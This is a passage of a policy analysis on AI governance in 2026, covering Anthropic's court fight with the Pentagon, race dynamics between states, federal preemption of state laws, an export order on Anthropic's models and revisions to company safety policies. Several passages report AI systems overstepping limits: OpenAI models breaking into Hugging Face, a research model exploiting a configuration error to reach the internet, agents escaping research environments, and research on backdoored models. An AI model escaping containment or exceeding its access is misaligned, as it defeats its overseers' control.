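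The majority's fear of hidden changes has some technical basis. At the hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will do, and tests only sample its behaviour. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that they could train a model to behave well until it saw a particular trigger, and that standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour.

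But this is true of every developer's models. If motive doesn't matter, Anthropic differs in that it said openly what it would not do. Every major developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them after a disagreement with the department. The main remaining limit is that the secretary must find the exclusion necessary, and courts defer heavily to such findings.

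### What is in force in December 2026

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged measures | The president's and Hegseth's directives, and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Result | For Anthropic on four of five claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Practical effect | Companies may deal with Anthropic, and eight agencies' terminations are unlawful | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

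The eight agencies include the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, according to MeriTalk. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, won on that claim because the record didn't show a final decision to stop using Claude. The ruling doesn't require any agency to buy Anthropic's products.

After the August decision, the account on Mondaq told contractors that the designation was no longer in effect. This was true only of the § 3252 designation, as the § 4713 designation had remained in force throughout. The scope of the ban on contractors is also less clear than the table suggests. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said in the California case that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using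 Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. The department did not say the same about § 4713, and the Associated Press describes the September ruling as allowing a ban on Anthropic's products in contractors' work for the Pentagon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that developers can't commit to safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic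 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept, because the ruling defines who can be a supply chain risk for every company that sells software to the government. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The request was still pending in late November, so the September ruling stands for now.

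### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it had red lines against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, much like Anthropic's. It said it would enforce them by running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety filters and involving employees with security clearances. In early March, after public criticism, it added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

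Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February. In April the press reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful use on classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

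OpenAI's weapons terms require human control wherever department policy requires it, so they change whenever the department rewrites its directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed the same. OpenAI's later term on surveillance is closer to Anthropic's, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but he was right that filters are difficult to rely on when officials can describe a surveillance task as ordinary data analysis.

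These contracts gave the Pentagon the legal term that Anthropic had refused. In June, according to MeriTalk, Michael said that the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, with little disruption. He was defending his own decision, so "little disruption" deserves some caution. The new terms permit more than Anthropic's did, but it is unknown how far the department has used them, and the court record does not show whether any competitor's model has carried out mass surveillance of Americans or fired a weapon without a person's involvement.

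The government still wanted Anthropic's help with cybersecurity. The NSA and NASA began using its Mythos model in April, while officials were defending the designation in court, and White House officials discussed working with the company. Lin saw this as proof that the government did not believe its own account of the risk. It also suggests that a developer can refuse more easily when its model is better than the alternatives.

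### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's argument is about democracy. Voters elect a president, who appoints a defence secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own conditions, commanders would fight under many different private rules, which might change when a company changed its chief executive. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't choose which targets its aircraft may bomb. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

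This argument is a strong reason not to give a company a say in operations, but a weak reason to punish a company that declines to sell. Anthropic didn't claim the right to stop the Pentagon from using someone else's model for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said he had other vendors to choose from. Both sides in the California case accepted that the department could choose its own supplier. They disagreed about whether it could also discourage other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

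Anthropic's argument is weaker on surveillance than on reliability. A manufacturer is well placed to judge what its product can't do safely, and an army ought to listen. But a manufacturer has no special authority to decide that surveillance Congress permits should be off limits. Amodei would reply that Congress hasn't considered the question, because the law predates the technology. That is probably true, but it is a better reason for Congress to act than for a supplier to fill the gap.

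The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful uses" has a similar weakness. The executive branch writes most of the rules on autonomous weapons, so in practice the Pentagon would decide what is lawful and then promise to do only that. Under both the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's, Congress has made almost none of the decisions.

The termination rule in NSPM-11 has since made the Pentagon's position general policy. A developer's own restrictions can therefore still keep its model out of military work it objects to, mostly because the developer loses the customer. The restrictions do much less to prevent the work itself, since another developer can usually supply a model.

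### Whether Anthropic's legal form mattered

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. Supporters hope such structures will keep a company to its principles when it faces financial or political pressure to abandon them, as Anthropic did in this dispute.

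But neither court attributed the refusal to the company's legal form, and neither did Anthropic's witnesses. Its chief science officer came closest, telling the California court that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That refers to the founders' intentions, which a company of any legal type can have. Amodei conducted the negotiations and publicly refused, and the government attacked him and his colleagues, with Hegseth complaining of "unelected tech executives" rather than trustees.

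A comparison with OpenAI supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, yet it accepted the lawful-use term on the day Anthropic was cut off. Directors of an ordinary company could probably have refused the contract too, because American courts rarely overrule a board's business judgement, and a board could easily argue that the restrictions protected the company's reputation.

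The legal form may still have helped by making it harder for investors to object, but there is no sign that they tried. It would have been properly tested if the executives had wanted to sign and the trustees had tried to stop them. Since its shares began trading in November, Anthropic has had public shareholders, who may be less patient than its early backers if another refusal puts billions of dollars at risk.

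## What governments in a race regulate and what they leave alone

A government that believes it is in a race to build the most capable AI has a motive to regulate its own developers lightly, since a rule that slows them may let a foreign rival get ahead. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

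A government might weaken its safety rules out of carelessness, because companies lobbied for it, or because it fears losing the race. A simple mathematical model from 2013 shows how that fear can lead even a government that takes the dangers seriously to do so.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

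A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, which is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but usually a decisive one if they range from 0 to 0.5.

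The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
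- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), where µ is the importance of skill, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If µ is at least e × n, they take full precautions. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows, and rises as skill becomes more important.

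If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams have room to take precautions, while weak teams take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by the runner-up's enmity. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4, and the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The runner-up would try, because it gets nothing if the leader wins, while its own AI would have an almost 20 percent chance of working. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions. A leader that is barely ahead of a hostile rival takes very few precautions.

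### Two states in a race

The United States and China can take the place of the teams, with each government setting by law the safety level that its developers must keep. Suppose that µ is 1, that each state considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and that neither knows how capable its developers are. Both then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

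Each state then has an expected payoff of 0.25, because it has an even chance of winning and its AI has an even chance of working. If both took complete precautions, each could expect 0.5. But without an agreement neither will keep taking them, because a state that cuts its safety by ε from that level gains ε and loses only ε/2.

The table gives the chance of a disaster for this case and three variations, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues and invented figures.

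| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each state knows its own | Each state knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| A third state joins | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two states with half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two states, and µ is 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when states don't know their own position, a result the paper describes as surprising. A state that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Once each state knows its own position, sharing that knowledge lowers the risk from 56 percent to 42 if the states are fairly friendly, but raises it from 33 percent to 42 if they are bitter enemies and skill matters more. Adding a state usually raises the risk. It doesn't when each state knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak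 states that gamble.

### Where states differ from the teams

Governments mostly regulate AI developers rather than build AI themselves. Several American companies are also racing one another, and a national rule that slows them all equally leaves none of them behind an American competitor. A legislature can therefore end the domestic race, which no single company can do by being careful, though the country would lose some ground to foreign rivals.

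The race in the paper ends when one team wins. Real developers release one model after another, and those behind often catch up, as DeepSeek did in January 2025. A state that is second for a few months still gets useful AI, so it has less to fear from losing than the teams in the paper do, unless it expects the leader's advantage to become permanent.

In the paper, a disaster hurts everyone equally. This fits an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes all human control, but many harms are more local. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another American company. If carelessness mainly hurts the country that tolerates it, other countries have less to fear from a careless rival winning the race, and so less reason to hurry.

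In the paper, each added point of safety always reduces speed by one point. Real rules vary much more in how long they delay a developer. California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish information, causes almost no delay, while a six-month ban on releasing a model causes a long one. A government in a race therefore has a reason to avoid the ban but hardly any reason to avoid the publication requirement.

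The teams also know exactly how dangerous their choices are and take the risk anyway. President Trump, by contrast, does not share the fear that AI could get out of control, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). A leader who thinks the risk is small can reject safety rules even without a race, so weak rules alone don't prove that fear of losing caused them.

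### Whether deregulation buys a lead

The race model predicts a policy that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, but he rejects the three claims on which he says the case for deregulation depends: that deregulation would produce a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation considerably, and that the faster country would end up more secure.

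On whether a lead can last, he cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The figure comes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which took it from a ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Two chatbots can please voters almost equally and still differ greatly at finding software flaws or doing research, so the figure probably understates the American lead in the abilities that matter most to a defence ministry.

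The larger problem for Abiri is that even a short lead can be valuable. If a country's companies get a model that finds software flaws three months before attackers have anything similar, the country can use that time to repair its banks and power grids. And if AI does more of the work of building its successors, a small lead could grow. The evidence that capabilities spread quickly is good, but a supporter of deregulation can accept it and still want that three-month lead.

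Abiri claims that good rules don't slow innovation, and the evidence on pollution and SB 53 suggests that this is true of light rules. He adds that environmental standards created Tesla and the Chinese manufacturer BYD rather than killing the car industry. Both companies also received a lot of public money, so the example is better evidence for combining rules with subsidies than for rules alone. The rules that would protect most against a catastrophe, such as a power to delay a dangerous release, would also slow developers the most, and Abiri's examples provide little evidence about such rules.

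Abiri's case is strongest on security. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation easier in the near term, and later to make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons. In the long term, he warns of a race to deploy systems that nobody can control. One of his examples is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Screening protects a country whichever AI the customer used, even one from a rival state. A duty on American developers to test their models protects Americans less, because a criminal can download a Chinese model instead. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger for some rules than for others, and he would need to make it rule by rule.

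The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly accepts this. It recommends removing federal rules that hinder AI and withholding AI funding from states with burdensome laws, but also government tests of frontier models for national-security risks and DNA screening for federally funded research. By December 2026 the president had acted on the funding proposal in an order against state laws, and had ordered officials to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, which are voluntary for developers.

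### Federal moves against state laws

States have passed most of the American laws that bind frontier developers, so the clearest test of the federal government's attitude is how it treats those state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri notes that the ban's supporters warned the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

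The president then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Trade Commission followed on 1 July 2026 with a draft policy statement, in which it argued that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

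Neither the order nor the draft repeals anything, and no court had endorsed the theory behind them by late November. The pressure has still had an effect in Colorado, which rewrote its 2024 AI Act before a court could rule on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements.

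A letter from the White House stopped an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed the bill, which resembled California's SB 53 and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill got no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

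A reasonable argument for a single federal law, unrelated to China, is that companies sell nationwide and fifty definitions of the same product are a nuisance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption that the group's own economist assumed. A federal law that replaced state duties with equal ones would remove the nuisance without weakening protection. The 2025 ban would have removed state duties without replacing them.

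Congress has been moving towards a replacement. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed it. Fiefia said at a Washington event on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

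The November elections probably made the stricter version more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and six more governorships, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois remain law until Congress passes something, and the president can veto whatever it passes.

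### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary commitments for developers' conduct at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI on the same day. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, work with independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

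On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026). Its task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead, and it also discusses the accord's implementation with the companies. Its officials have to weigh a developer's failed audit against a goal that the audit might delay.

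The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the administration met the signatories, though a company that misses one breaks no law. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

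Voluntary commitments can still gain some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that over time they can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If someone harmed by a model sued its developer for negligence, the developer's lack of an outside auditor would look worse after six competitors had promised to hire one.

### Europe's postponement and the talks with China

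The EU loosened its rules in the same year, when the July amendments postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission said that technical standards were late and that some member states had not appointed authorities to supervise companies. But it proposed the delay as part of a programme to make European business more competitive, and its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which Abiri cites, commits the EU to becoming a global leader in AI.

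The race model explains only part of this. If the EU feared losing a race for the most capable AI, it should have relaxed its rules on the most capable models first, but it left them in place. The Commission gained its power to enforce them in August 2026, on schedule. One explanation is that these rules fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, so they would do little to slow Europe in a race, while the high-risk duties fall on European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. Another is that the standards for the high-risk duties were missing, while the rules on models rely on a code of practice that was already finished. Both may be true, and they are hard to separate.

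Rivals in a race also have a reason to talk, because in the race model both states do better if they agree to take precautions. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue does not commit either government to any safety rule.

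The race model is more useful for deciding what the two governments should share than whether they should talk. In the table above, knowing each other's capabilities helps friendly states and can hurt hostile ones. But a warning that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory reveals little about who is ahead and lets the other side protect itself, so a channel for reporting such incidents is a sensible first step for hostile states.

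### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The US government has left developers' conduct mostly to promises, but in June 2026 it imposed a binding requirement on one of them within a day. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public model built from the same technology as Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, which only selected organisations could use. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even one working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its other models were unaffected.

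Another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Press reports named Amazon as one of the companies that had complained, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. It added that recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer if it became the general standard.

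The letter was an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports without first publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

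Both provisions exist, but the department used them in new ways. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The provision about the intelligence services of a few countries is also a weak basis for a ban that included Canadians and Britons.

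The order also fitted badly with the administration's own policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order giving officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which models it should cover. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that this work was almost certainly unfinished ten days later.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It had built its product with Fable 5 and lost access immediately, as did its developers in Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company that loses access can't catch up with competitors that keep working (CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers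 and asked the court to cancel it. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Anthropic did not join the lawsuit.

The government lifted the order before any court could rule on the question. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to certain trusted partners, around 100 organisations according to Engadget. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, DW reports, Anthropic agreed among other things to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Lifting the order after 18 days gave Legion most of what it was asking for, so the department's reading of the export rules remains untested in court.

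The speed depended on Anthropic complying. A developer that kept its models running and went to court might have won, because the legal theory was so new, but it would have risked criminal penalties while it waited for a ruling. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. For a company that sells mainly to businesses, losing its best models for 18 days was probably less harmful than a third case.

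### Foreign access and conduct at home

The order restricted who could use the models but not how Anthropic built, tested or used them. On the evening of 12 June, an American engineer at Anthropic could lawfully keep using Mythos 5 for any purpose, but a Canadian colleague could not use it. The risk of the model escaping from a test did not depend on the nationality of the engineer running it.

The law explains part of the difference. Congress has given the president broad powers over exports, which he can use against a single company by sending it a letter, but no comparable power over how a company trains a model or uses it in-house. The race explains another part, because keeping a model from foreigners protects the country's lead, while a rule on testing may reduce it. Chips fit the same pattern. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 members of both parties pushed for stricter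 controls on chip exports in the annual defence bill.

Export controls could plausibly also make developers safer. In the race model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, so a government that keeps its technology from rivals gives its own developers time to be careful. But this works only if developers use that time, and the June order did not require Anthropic or its American competitors to test their models more thoroughly.

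The line between foreign access and domestic conduct is less clear in practice than in law. The government objected to Anthropic's safeguards, and its condition for lifting the export order was a promise about Anthropic's own security work. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No law required this, but the developer had just seen Anthropic lose its best models for two weeks. The threat of an export order can therefore work as an informal licensing requirement for new releases, without published criteria or a right of appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

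The break-in at Hugging Face came less than a month after the government lifted the order. The Commerce Department sent no similar letter afterward, although in June it had acted on a demonstration that, according to Anthropic, uncovered a few minor flaws. An export rule did not suit the case because the models had crossed a network boundary inside the United States and no foreigner had asked for access.

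The summer's incidents changed what the administration asks of developers, but so far the request is still voluntary. One of the controls that the accord's signatories promised to announce by the end of December is meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a phrase that fits what happened at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would make audits and incident reports a federal duty, but its sponsors were already working on a federal framework in June, before the break-in, and the House had not passed it by early December.

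## Laws and company commitments compared

A company can loosen its own restraints when they put it at a competitive disadvantage. A government can also weaken a law by exempting a customer or postponing a requirement. The table compares outside law with internal structure on five questions.

| Question | Outside law | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule? | A legislature, though officials alone can change most rules on military use | The board or chief executive, sometimes after consulting trustees |
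| How fast? | Months or years for a statute, a day for an export order | As fast as the board can meet |
| Who enforces it? | Regulators and courts | The company, under some pressure from staff, trustees and outside reviewers |
| Does it bind rivals? | Yes, if they have the link that the law relies on | No |
| Does it cover defence work? | Mostly not | Yes, if the customer accepts the terms |

Few people dispute that one company's promise does not bind its competitors. The other answers are more disputed, and events in 2026 tested most of them.

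### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tied each threshold to stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

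Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures on its own. The new policy adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

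Anthropic has kept part of its old promise, with conditions. If it is about to have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of a catastrophe. This promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

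Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but laboratory trials that might show a high risk took so long that stronger models existed by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had not joined in as Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

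The policy also argues that if one developer in a race paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The argument is coherent, but it counts against any promise a company makes alone that would put it at a disadvantage. A promise to pause matters only when a competitor might get ahead, which is when the argument would justify breaking it. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

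Anthropic's best defence is that admitting it would not pause alone was more honest than keeping the promise on paper and writing safeguards that were easy to meet. It could have done the latter because it had never fully defined the safeguards for its highest thresholds. The blogger thezvi still objected, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it found reasonable. Both points are right, since the new policy describes Anthropic's intentions more accurately but constrains it less.

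The revision came out on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, but the two matters were separate. One of the revision's main supporters inside the company had advocated it for about a year, and Anthropic kept both restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed.

### Who can change a company's policy

Under the February version of the policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore has no veto, although it can elect most of the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give the public advance notice.

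The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth since February. Many of the changes were small, and some tightened the policy. According to Anthropic's online version history (2026), the April changes clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and they let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

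An earlier case shows how hard it is for a company to enforce a rule that it also writes. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. A company that misses a legal deadline can't double the time allowed, though Anthropic's explanation is plausible and few regulators would have fined a company for being three days late.

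Law is clearly harder to change than a company commitment only where a legislature made the rule. The Pentagon, for example, can change its directive on autonomous weapons about as easily as Anthropic can change its policy.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Within six months of withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its work, and so did OpenAI.

OpenAI was the first to act. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At that point OpenAI was still holding back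 its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

A separate delay affected Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

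Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

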